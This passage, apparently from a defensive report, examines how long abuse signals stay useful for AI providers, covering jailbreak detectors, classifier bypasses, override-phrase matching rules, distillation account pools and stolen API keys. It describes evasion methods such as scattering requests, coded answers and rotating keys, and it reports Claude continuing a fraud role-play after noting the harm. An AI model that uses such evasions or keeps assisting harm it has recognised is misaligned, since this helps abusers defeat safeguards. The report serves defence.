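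The standard remedy for the first error is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each case only while it is under observation. Suppose that four of ten servers go offline on day 5, and the researchers lose track of three others on day 10 while they are still running. One of the remaining three goes offline on day 20. Six of the ten servers lasted past day 5, and two of the three still under observation lasted past day 20, so the estimated share still running after day 20 is 6/10 × 2/3, or 40%. Counting the three lost servers as offline would give 20%.

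The method doesn't help with lifetimes that began before the first observation, unless researchers can find out when they started. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, measures uptime from the moment a URL enters a blocklist until the domain stops working. It checks after 5 minutes and then at growing intervals for about a month. This is a sensible way to measure how quickly registrars respond, but it leaves out any time the domain was in use before the listing.

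### A formula for ageing indicators

Defenders who share indicators need some rule for trusting old ones less. MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations exchange threat information, can give each indicator a score that falls with time. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, proposed the formula:

score = base × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

The base is a number from 0 to 100 that reflects confidence in the source. The variable t is the time since anyone last saw the indicator in real traffic, and τ is the age at which the score reaches zero. The decay speed, δ, controls the shape of the score's decline. A new sighting resets the score to its base.

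Take an address with a base of 80 and an end-time τ of 7 days:

| Days since last sighting | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 69 | 50 |
| 3.5 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| 6 | 21 | 11 | 6 |

With δ = 1 the score falls in a straight line, so it is half the base after 3.5 days. With δ = 0.5 it falls slowly at first and then faster. Three quarters of the base remains after 3.5 days, because (3.5/7)² is 0.25. With δ = 2 most of the loss comes early.

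Iklody and colleagues wanted the option of slow decay at the start because they expected that attackers would probably still be using an address soon after its first sighting. They expected the attackers to leave as more organisations blocked the address, after which the internet provider might give it to an innocent customer. An exponential curve can't follow this pattern, because it always drops fastest at the beginning and never quite reaches zero. A simple linear rule doesn't let users set the decay rate and the end-time separately, because the rate determines the end-time.

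Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, fitted the formula to 583,783 phishing URLs. They chose an end-time of 5 days and a curve that fell to half the base score after 3 days. In a two-month simulation, about 40% of the removals came too early. They had excluded long-lived URLs as outliers before choosing these values, which probably explains some of the early removals. That exclusion is awkward because Oest and colleagues traced many victims to a small number of persistent campaigns.

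The published settings are worth checking before reuse. For a hacked web server with a 7-day end-time, Mokaddem and colleagues wanted the score to halve after 48 hours and printed δ = 0.55. In their formula, that value leaves about 72 of the original 80 points after 48 hours. Halving the score requires a δ of about 1.8, so they seem to have printed 1/δ by mistake. The phishing setting has the same problem. They printed 1.3, but the curve they describe needs about 0.74.

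A score of 40 shows how far the address has moved along a schedule that somebody chose, so it doesn't mean that the address has a 40% chance of still being malicious.

### How long to keep an indicator

Deleting an indicator early risks missing an attack, and keeping it takes money and attention. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) estimated the best compromise using security logs from a company with more than 300,000 employees. The company had about 14 million indicators, but only 5,789 of them, or roughly one in 2,400, matched anything in its systems over 724 days.

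The researchers added a fixed cost for each day of monitoring each indicator to a cost for each sighting that came after the company had stopped monitoring the indicator. They replayed the logs with different retention times, restarting an indicator's retention period whenever it matched. If a missed sighting costs 10,000 times as much as a day of monitoring one indicator, the cheapest retention time is 248 days. At 100,000 times, it rises to about 500 days. Below 2,152 times, it isn't worth monitoring anything, and above about 10.5 million times, the company should monitor every indicator for the full 724 days.

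These periods are much longer than most servers and phishing pages last, partly because some matches come very late. For most types of indicator, around 70% of those that ever matched did so soon after their creation, but the other 30% first matched at times spread across the whole period, some more than a year later. Hashes went longer between sightings than addresses did, so Tostes and colleagues recommend keeping addresses for less time.

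In Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* (2025), the security specialist Erik Hjelmvik objects that calculations like this one produce "poor and misleading guidance" because they leave out false positives. An address used to control hacked machines one week may host a legitimate service the next. Analysts waste time investigating these false matches and may start to overlook real ones. Hjelmvik suggests keeping an address for a couple of weeks after its last sighting and a domain perhaps a little longer. Many indicators are also out of date by the time analysts receive them. The security company Recorded Future found that control servers appeared in other sources an average of 33 days after it had discovered them.

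The objection is strong. Tostes and colleagues mention the attention that alarms require, but their formula applies the same penalty to a day of monitoring whether an indicator causes no false alarms or fifty. Their data record when each match happened and what type of indicator it involved, but not whether it was a real attack. Some of the late matches that favour long retention may therefore be innocent traffic to an address that has changed hands.

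Suppose, using invented figures, that catching an attack is worth $10,000, monitoring an address costs $1 a day, and each false alarm costs $50 in analyst time. If the address has a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing an attack on a given day, monitoring it is worth $5 a day and the company should continue. If a legitimate business then takes over the address and sets off a false alarm every five days, the alarms cost $10 a day and the company should stop monitoring it, even if the chance of catching an attack hasn't changed.

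A file hash seldom has this problem, because nobody reassigns it to a new owner. It can still produce false positives if someone listed it by mistake, for instance because a legitimate file came bundled with the malware. Usually, an old hash stops matching anything. Keeping hashes for a long time is reasonable if storage is cheap, but an old address can flag its new owner, so it makes little sense to use the same retention period for both.

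### What carries over to model APIs

No one appears to have published a comparable measurement of the addresses and domains used to abuse model APIs. The closest is probably *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), which tracked publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machine, and recorded 152,137 addresses over a year. Individual addresses came and went quickly, but the software versions, models, hosting companies and organisations behind the machines stayed fairly stable. This is the same pattern of short-lived addresses around a steadier operation. However, the study counted exposed machines, whose owners may simply have been careless, rather than people misusing a commercial service.

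The measured lifetimes may be longer than a model provider should expect. A phishing page or control server has to stay where victims or infected machines can find it, and the attackers Tanabe and colleagues studied lost contact with their devices when a server went offline. Someone who sends requests to a model doesn't need to be found, so they can switch proxies in the middle of a conversation and lose almost nothing. But they have little reason to switch until the provider reacts, so an address that the provider hasn't acted on could last for months.

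False positives are also likely to be worse, because an attacker and an innocent user may share a commercial proxy or VPN address at the same time, whereas the innocent user of a control server's address often arrives after the attacker has left. Phishing already has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues found that 99.8% of the addresses behind phishing pages belonged to large shared services that deliver many companies' websites, which makes blocking by address largely ineffective.

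A provider could use its own logs to measure decay more completely than any outsider could. It would keep the addresses and domains from banned operations, record later matches, and have investigators check a sample after a day, a week and a month. This would give the precision of each kind of indicator at each age, which none of the lifetime studies report. The provider could not act on the matches during the test, because once it blocks an address, it can no longer see how long the adversary would have kept using it.

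## Prompts and other text

The words a user types are the easiest signal for an adversary to change, since anyone can reword a prompt in seconds. How much rewording helps depends on how the provider matches text and on whether the new prompt still gets the adversary what they want. Email spam offers the longest record of adversaries changing text to evade filters, because researchers kept millions of dated messages and can run old filters on them.

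### Which spam tricks died out

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, contains hundreds of hand-written rules, including one that looks for common misspellings of Viagra. Each rule that matches adds to a message's score, and a total above 5 usually marks the message as spam. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb applied 495 of these rules to a large archive of spam and tracked how often the trick each rule detects appeared from month to month. Of these tricks, 236 (48%) fell to zero or close to it. Another 64 (13%) stayed steady to the end of the study even though the filter could detect them, and the remaining 195 fluctuated or mixed the two patterns.

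Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), report these counts and repeat the exercise with 169,274 emails from 2003 to 2007. They classified 51% of the tricks as extinct and 31% as surviving. Their formula may overstate extinction, because a trick can't count as a survivor if it is missing from the final month. A trick used in one spam email out of 3,000 would have about a one-in-three chance of being missing from a month of average size in their data. Pu and Webb never published their own formula, so it is hard to say whether their figure has the same problem.

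Neither study compared different versions of the filter. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam emails from 1998 to 2010. This let them compare how common a trick was before and after the filter gained a rule against it:

| Trick | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
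|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Email address for "remove me" requests | 2002 | 11% | Almost none |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives four numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug names | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

The tricks that disappeared were mostly habits of bulk-mailing software, which spammers could drop without losing any sales. The ten lasting tricks that Guerra and colleagues list are more mixed. Half concern the name a sending computer gives when it contacts a mail server, not the wording of the message. These probably spread because spammers had moved to networks of hacked home computers. Drug names also lasted, and they are part of the advertisement, but the rule against them was less than a year old when the data ended, so spammers had had little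 time to respond.

The timing doesn't always support the idea that filters made a spam trick disappear. Pu and Webb thought that spammers abandoned a family of tricks for hiding words in a web page's code because filters had learned to detect them. Guerra and colleagues agree, noting that SpamAssassin gained the relevant rules in 2004. However, the decline had begun at the end of 2003, so something else must have started it. Guerra and colleagues also found that each version of SpamAssassin worked best on spam from the year before its release. This isn't clear evidence that spammers adapted to the filter, because the developers wrote the rules from spam they had already seen, and those rules would fit that year best even if no spammer reacted to them.

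Old rules kept some of their value. In 2010, roughly 40% of spam matched an older version better than the newest one. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders still used old software or believed in old methods. They also found that the share best matched by the 2007 version was rising again in 2010, and suspected that spammers had returned to tricks the newer version no longer detected well. Dalvi and colleagues had seen a similar cycle in their simulated contest.

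### Filters that weigh words

By the early 2000s many filters learned from examples instead of relying only on hand-written rules. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight and adds the weights up:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word in the sum has a positive weight if it appears more often in spam than in legitimate email, and a negative weight if the reverse is true. The filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can misspell a word typical of spam to remove its positive weight, but can also leave the advertisement unchanged and add words typical of legitimate email until the total no longer exceeds the threshold.

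In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words a spammer must add to get blocked email past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 emails labelled by Hotmail users. An attacker with no access to the filter could guess which words were innocent by comparing public collections of ordinary English with public collections of spam. With the best choice of collection, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and adding 149 got half past the more accurate maximum entropy filter. Adding random dictionary words made things worse for the attacker, because so many spammers had already done this that the filters had learned to treat such words as signs of spam.

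An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones got through did far better. After about 62,000 tests, the attacker could defeat the naive Bayes filter with 29 words. Defeating the maximum entropy filter took about 69,000 tests but only 9 words. That filter had missed 31% less spam before the attack, but it was easier to fool because it put very large weights on some words. So a provider can't judge how durable a text detector will be from its accuracy on recent traffic. Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of legitimate email, partly to allow for mislabelled messages. The filters were more vulnerable at 5%, and a model provider has to keep the share of legitimate messages it blocks to a small fraction of that.

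Retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. In one test, the attack made a naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and a maximum entropy filter block over 99.9% less. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 emails that included attacked spam, both blocked about as much as before the attack. But the attacker kept using the same list of 1,000 words. A real spammer would look for new ones, so the defence works only if the filter learns faster than the spammer does, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is the case.

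### From exact strings to classifiers

A model provider can choose from the same range of methods as an email company, plus some newer ones.

The simplest method is to search each prompt for an exact string. This produces almost no false alarms if the string is long and unusual, but changing one character inside it defeats the search. A hash of the whole prompt is even more brittle, because a change anywhere in the prompt defeats it. But a company can store a hash, or share it with another company, without keeping or revealing what the user wrote.

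A pattern rule allows for some variation. Splunk's *Detection*, a published rule for prompts sent to Claude through Amazon's cloud service, includes a search for words such as "ignore" or "forget" followed within about 30 characters by phrases such as "previous instructions". This search will catch many small changes of wording but miss synonyms that its author didn't list. It will also flag a prompt in which a teacher quotes the phrase to explain this kind of attack.

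Embeddings compare meanings instead of characters. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b, a common measure of similarity is the cosine:

similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The provider flags a prompt whose embedding is close enough to that of a known bad one. A paraphrase usually stays close, so rewording alone does little to avoid detection, although a user can move the embedding by burying the request in a long document about something else. Matching by similarity also reduces precision, because a poisoner and a nurse treating a poisoned patient may write very similar questions with similar embeddings.

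A trained classifier learns to separate harmful text from harmless text using labelled examples of both, so it can learn to distinguish the nurse from the poisoner if their prompts contain any clue. It can also recognise wordings that nobody has listed. How well it detects a new disguise depends on whether the disguise resembles its training data, which is hard to know in advance. Many classifiers can process a prompt in a fraction of a second, so a provider can use them on all its traffic.

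### How a jailbreak detector goes out of date

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. A "universal" jailbreak is a template, often an elaborate role-play, to which the user can attach any harmful request. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated from February to December 2023 to see how a detector would perform as jailbreaks changed.

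Most of the jailbreaks are reconstructions of what users might have sent. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day they drew ten templates at random, favouring those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, for a total of 3,000 jailbreaks over ten months. They hand-picked another 900 from prompts shared on forums and similar sites. They paired nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful request so that the detector couldn't simply memorise the requests. The benign queries came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

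The detector was a small language model trained to classify prompts. When it was trained on the first month of data and not retrained, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then tried retraining it every week without any new human labels. The current detector labelled all of that week's prompts, the researchers treated its labels as correct, and they trained a new detector on everything collected so far. As the table shows, this worked as well as having people label every prompt:

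| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| First month only, tested on the last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Own labels, tested on the last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A detector can learn from its own labels when jailbreaks change gradually. A slightly altered template still looks suspicious enough for the current detector to label it correctly, and training on that example prepares the next detector for a further alteration. If a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, the detector labels it benign and is then trained on that wrong label as if it were correct.

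Even in this data, the method depended on having enough human labels at the start. When Piet and colleagues used one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.0% for a detector they never retrained. It did better than the fixed detector at a 0.3% false positive rate, missing 2.7% instead of 4.5%, but it couldn't reach a 0.1% rate. A version that retrained only the model's final layer, which takes less compute, also got worse when it learned from its own labels.

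Real traffic would probably be harder, because jailbreaks make up about a sixth of the dataset and are likely much rarer in real use. On the dataset, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate correctly labels almost 3,900 jailbreaks and mislabels only about 20 benign queries. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a million prompts would contain 100 jailbreaks, and the same detector would flag nearly all of them along with about 1,000 benign prompts. About 91% of the prompts it then learned from as jailbreaks would be benign. With a 1% false positive rate, about 99% would be.

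A more serious limitation is that Piet and colleagues assume the attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The drift they measured comes from people discovering, sharing and abandoning templates to fool the chatbot. It is weak evidence of how the detector would fare against someone who tests prompts against it, as the attacker did in Lowd and Meek's study, where two filters lost most of their value in a single attack. The jailbreaks are also from 2023, when much of the activity was copying popular templates from public sites, and the study leaves out attacks spread over several messages. The miss rate of 5.5% after nine months is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast. It does suggest that a text detector can remain useful for months against users who copy what others have posted.

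### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues also built a detector, called active monitoring, that largely ignores how a prompt reads. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak has to work with many different requests.

The system examines only prompts whose answers an automated moderation tool has judged harmful. A language model separates each prompt into a template and a harmful request. The system then combines the template with each of ten other harmful requests, all about different kinds of harm, and sends the new prompts to a small model that normally refuses all ten requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system counts the template as a jailbreak.

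The variety matters because some long prompts make the model answer the original request, whatever new request the system attaches. All ten answers are then harmful in the same way, so the prompt scores one. If the model refuses the new requests, the template does not generalize.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the detection rate, but the results show it is the miss rate.) It missed 18.5% of all attempts, mainly because it ignores those that fail. The retrained text classifier missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate, so active monitoring is clearly worse on familiar jailbreaks.

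Active monitoring did much better than the text classifier on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues tried two automated methods of generating jailbreaks that were absent from their dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the text classifier caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring's accuracy also stayed constant over the ten months, as one would expect, because a prompt must still unlock harmful answers to count as a jailbreak.

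Adversaries can still evade the test with a prompt tailored to one request, because it fails with the other ten. Nonsense text can also disrupt the step that separates the template from the request. The test requires many extra model calls for each suspicious prompt. Piet and colleagues recommend it mainly for finding new attacks, which analysts can add to the classifier's training data. This would supply the human labels that self-training lacks.

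### Classifiers on a commercial model

More recent work comes from developers protecting the models they sell. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic revised its classifiers for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the older system, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer without access to the prompt. Testers got past both by scattering pieces of a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

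The replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. Scattered pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to put them together, and a code is easier to spot next to the text that defines it.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight questions about such weapons. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in about 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was roughly half the old system's, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak, testers would be expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, and they would find two or fewer about one time in five.

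The final version adds a first stage that takes little compute. A probe of the model's internal activity, similar to the classifier that Alfano and colleagues built, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a language model for a closer look. The system then combines both scores. The probe's errors overlapped less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' errors did with each other, so adding a probe to a text classifier helped more than adding a second text classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. None found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the paid programme had found such jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

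Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, which is half the rate used in the stricter setting in the study by Piet and colleagues. The system used 3.5% as much compute as the older one.

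These classifiers have an advantage that spam filters lacked, because disguising the text can make the model's answer less useful to the adversary. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a set of difficult science questions with Claude Opus 4. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Adding innocent words to an advertisement barely weakens it, but a person who needs exact technical instructions may get much worse ones and has to wonder which parts are wrong. The gap between the two disguises is worrying, however, because it suggests that an attacker who keeps searching could find one that reduces accuracy even less.

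Weapons of this kind are also a narrow subject, where the answer's text is itself harmful. Many other operations, such as the dating-app fraud, produce text that looks harmless when each exchange is read alone. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled from that case, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but still answered in character.

### When fixed strings last

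*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the technology company Cisco still writes rules that match fixed text, even though users can easily reword a prompt. Each night, Cisco's system collects newly published attacks on language models and ranks them for analysts. If an attack relies on a recognisable template, an analyst can write a rule for it in YARA, a language that security companies have long used to describe malware. Meanwhile, the company generates examples of the attack and uses them to train its classifiers.

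The classifiers generalise better, but releasing a new version takes days to weeks, because retraining can change how a classifier labels prompts unrelated to the new attack, and a customer's product might suddenly stop working. A rule's effects are much easier to predict. Before release, Cisco runs the rule on a large store of past prompts and sees exactly which additional ones it would flag. Swanda and colleagues also use rules to correct classifiers' false alarms. Their account shows that rules are quick and safe to deploy, but they don't report how long a rule typically stays useful.

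Rules are likely to last longest when software writes the prompts. A person who types the same request repeatedly will vary it without meaning to, but a program inserts the same block of text every time until somebody edits it. In the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, run by operators affiliated with Alibaba, the software added a fixed prompt to each request. Operators of such software also have a reason to keep the wording, since changing it could alter the format or quality of the answers they are collecting.

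To use this signal, a provider can hash the fixed block of text or search for a distinctive sentence in it, either of which would match every time. Hashing the whole request would never produce the same hash twice, because the question changes each time. Repetition alone is weak evidence of misuse, since popular coding tools also send identical instructions from thousands of accounts. The fixed text also has to contain something that indicates its purpose, such as an instruction to write out reasoning that the model normally keeps hidden.

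A fixed block of prompt text can abruptly stop being a useful signal, because the operator can reword it in a few minutes and switch every account to the new version at once. The AI lab that tried more than twelve thousand ways of extracting Claude's reasoning had, in effect, prepared a stock of replacements. The signal therefore lasts as long as the operator doesn't know that the text is giving the operation away. Until then, it can identify accounts that share no payment card, address or other detail.

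## Accounts, payment details and network addresses

Providers usually ban accounts they identify as abusive. How much a ban hinders the operator depends on what resources they have left and on the price of another account. Researchers know a fair amount about that price because sellers openly advertise fake accounts and supply them by the thousand.

### What a ban takes away

A ban ends access through one login or key. It also removes any privileges the account had earned, such as higher usage limits. If the provider blocks the card, phone number or identity document behind the account, the operator has to replace those too.

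An operator whose account is banned still has the prompts, the software that sends the requests, any other accounts and everything the model has already produced. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a platform that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on models installed on local machines, so banning the account did not affect it.

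A ban does the most harm to someone with a single account and a long history, who is more likely to be an ordinary customer than a professional abuser. An operator with thousands of accounts can budget for replacing the banned ones.

### What an account costs

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, measured that expense on Twitter. With the company's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts from 27 sellers between June 2012 and April 2013. Prices ran from $0.01 to $0.20 per account, with a median of $0.04, and sellers filled 70% of orders within a day.

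This price directly estimates the cost of change for the account signal. It covers everything a seller must do to register an account, so comparing prices shows roughly how much each obstacle adds. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without. Phone verification seemed to add much more. Sellers asked about $0.10 for a Facebook account without it and $0.45 to $1.50 for one with it. However, the researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't check that the others were genuine.

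CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, blocked 92% of the sellers' attempts when Twitter required one. But Twitter required one only when an internet address had already been used to register other accounts, and sellers had enough fresh addresses to avoid the puzzle for 65% of the accounts they sold. The seller with the most addresses had an estimated 22,000 available on a single day.

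Counting registrations per address didn't separate these sellers from the public very well either. A rule that flagged every address with ten or more Twitter registrations would have caught half of the sellers' addresses and 27% of the addresses behind legitimate accounts. Some of those legitimate addresses probably belonged to mobile networks. The same rule would have caught 74% of the addresses used by Twitter's other spammers, who were less careful.

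Twitter disabled new accounts on weaker evidence than old ones, to avoid hurting established users, so sellers also advertised "pre-aged" accounts. They typically held an account for a month before selling it, and one seller's stock had a median age of 323 days. If a provider trusts older accounts more, an adversary can gain that trust by waiting or by buying an old account.

### What happened to prices after defenders acted

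Thomas and colleagues used the accounts they had bought to build a classifier that recognized how each seller's software registered accounts. It relied on the pattern of the names, the browser details, how quickly the software filled in the form and which steps it skipped after signing up. They ran the classifier on a year of past registrations, which the sellers could no longer change. Twitter then disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered.

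Of 14,067 accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already dead. Two weeks later they bought another 6,879, and 54% were dead.

Twitter's purge destroyed the sellers' stock of accounts but didn't make new ones any harder to register. Advertised prices barely moved, but the cost of a working account rose sharply for a short time. At $0.04 per account, with one in ten working, a buyer who got no refunds or replacements would have paid $0.40 for each usable account, ten times the earlier cost. Two weeks later, 46% worked, and the cost had fallen to about $0.09.

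Before the purge, the registration patterns stayed stable for long periods, though several sellers changed theirs around October and January, perhaps because of an update to software they shared. This stability is weak evidence of how long the patterns would last once Twitter used them to block sign-ups, and Thomas and colleagues state that they didn't design the classifier to stay accurate against sellers who were adapting to it.

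Google got a different result by changing the registration process. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked the price of phone-verified Google accounts in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014). The accounts sold for $85 to $500 per thousand. Prices in part of the market fell by 30–40%, probably because sellers had found free internet phone numbers that cost them little more than solving a CAPTCHA. Accounts verified with these numbers made up 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

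In January, Google blocked those numbers. It also set a limit of one account per number for other known internet phone numbers and for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Account prices returned to their level before the loophole. When the researchers bought 2,478 more accounts in April, the carrier that had supplied 80% of the numbers now supplied only 12%, and some sellers had moved to internet phone services that the team had not seen before.

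The falling price was therefore a warning to Google that a defence was failing. The price's recovery shows that Google closed one cheap route, but abuse may not have fallen, since accounts were still on sale at the old price. Google also had to be careful about what it blocked, because about 41% of the registrations through the most abused carrier were legitimate.

More recent prices vary widely by country. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), passing one text-message check cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number, $0.26 with an American one and $0.10 with a British one in the year to July 2025. The researchers attribute the high Japanese price to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. An operator who can choose the country will buy where numbers are cheap, so a provider that accepts numbers from everywhere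 gets little benefit from Japan's strict rules.

Advertised prices still need to be adjusted for failed attempts. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90% with another. Prices also change with demand. In the month before national elections, verification cost 12% more for Telegram and 15% more for WhatsApp, apparently because influence operations were buying. A provider that saw such a rise might wrongly attribute it to its own defences.

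These figures are only a rough guide to the price of an account with an AI company, because such an account usually also needs a payment method. *SecuritySnack* (2026), from the domain-tracking company DomainTools, found that the markets reselling accounts had kept growing since late 2024.

### Account pools behind distillation

The largest account pools in Anthropic's September 2026 report served illicit distillation, the covert, large-scale collection of a model's answers in order to train another model without permission. Anthropic attributed campaigns to several Chinese AI developers and gave enough figures for four of them to work out how hard each account was working:

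| Developer | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Peak day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | Under 6 |

The figures in the last column are this report's own calculations. The Zhipu row covers only part of Zhipu's activity. If everything Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in those ten days went through the same 273 accounts, the figure in the last column would be about 1,100.

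A limit of 100 exchanges a day would catch the average Alibaba or Zhipu account, along with many busy developers, but miss the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account. Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and the requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model while the company silently passed their questions to Claude. These accounts must have been especially hard to pick out one at a time, because an account that sends six ordinary questions a day from Singapore looks like it belongs to a person there.

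Spreading the work this thinly takes more accounts, but they are cheap. Even at the earlier example's price of $10 each, 5,380 accounts would cost about $54,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models.

Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which it quickly replaced after a ban, shows how operators avoid reusing details across accounts. The pool used disposable email addresses, residential proxies (which route traffic through household internet connections) and virtual payment cards. A payment card is normally a good link between accounts because few people share one, but issuers can generate virtual cards in quantity, so every account can have its own number. Other proxy services used stolen cards. Blocking a stolen card also blocks its owner, and blocking a residential address may block a household that doesn't know a stranger is using its connection.

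Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day. It doesn't say when it banned the first pool, so we can't tell from the total how much the ban disrupted the campaign. But the campaign can't have been interrupted for most of the period, because 151 million exchanges would take about 50 days even at the peak rate of 3 million a day.

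Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the three developers were using the same proxy services. A shared account is better evidence of which proxy service supplied it than of which developer used it. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them as a group, which requires finding links between the accounts.

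SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. No account ban would have stopped SenseTime from getting transcripts this way.

Anthropic's account counts are more reliable than its attributions, because the accounts are in its own records but it has to infer who was behind them. It says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it hasn't published the evidence an outsider would need to check them. The Next Web notes that Beijing has rejected a US intelligence advisory accusing six Chinese firms.

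### When the account belongs to somebody else

A stolen API key comes with an account history that no account seller can imitate. The account may be years old, with a good payment record and perhaps a verified business behind it. These signals normally lower a provider's suspicion, so they protect the thief. The thief can also resell the key, or run a large workload and leave the owner with the bill.

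In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist wrote a program that searched publicly available software packages for keys their owners had left inside, checked which worked and rotated requests among them. Anthropic says this let the hacktivist's traffic blend in with the legitimate owners' traffic. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations it targeted.

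Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, took AI keys from organisations they had already broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised. A stolen key should be a short-lived signal because the provider only has to cancel it, so periods of one month and of three weeks are long. These cases may not be typical, because Anthropic chose notable ones for its report and couldn't include thefts that nobody had noticed.

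A provider can still compare an account's current activity with its past activity. If a thief sends 2,000 requests a day using the key of a small developer who normally sends 50, traffic rises to 41 times its usual level. The same requests are harder to notice on the key of a company that sends 100,000 a day, because they raise traffic by only 2%, well within ordinary daily variation. Thieves can also make each change smaller by spreading the work over several keys. The content of the requests may still look out of place, for instance if a retailer's customer-service account starts scanning a government network.

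Banning the account would punish the victim. Cancelling the key and warning the owner is more precise, but the owner may lose the next key in the same way. Anthropic describes criminals who distributed malware disguised as popular AI tools, which stole every login on the victim's device. After a victim reset a compromised account, the malware sent the criminals the new session.

Once a thief has a working search program, finding another key takes almost no effort. But the supply depends on customers carelessly exposing their keys, so a provider may be able to make keys harder to steal by searching public code for its own and cancelling them first.

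### What identity checks add

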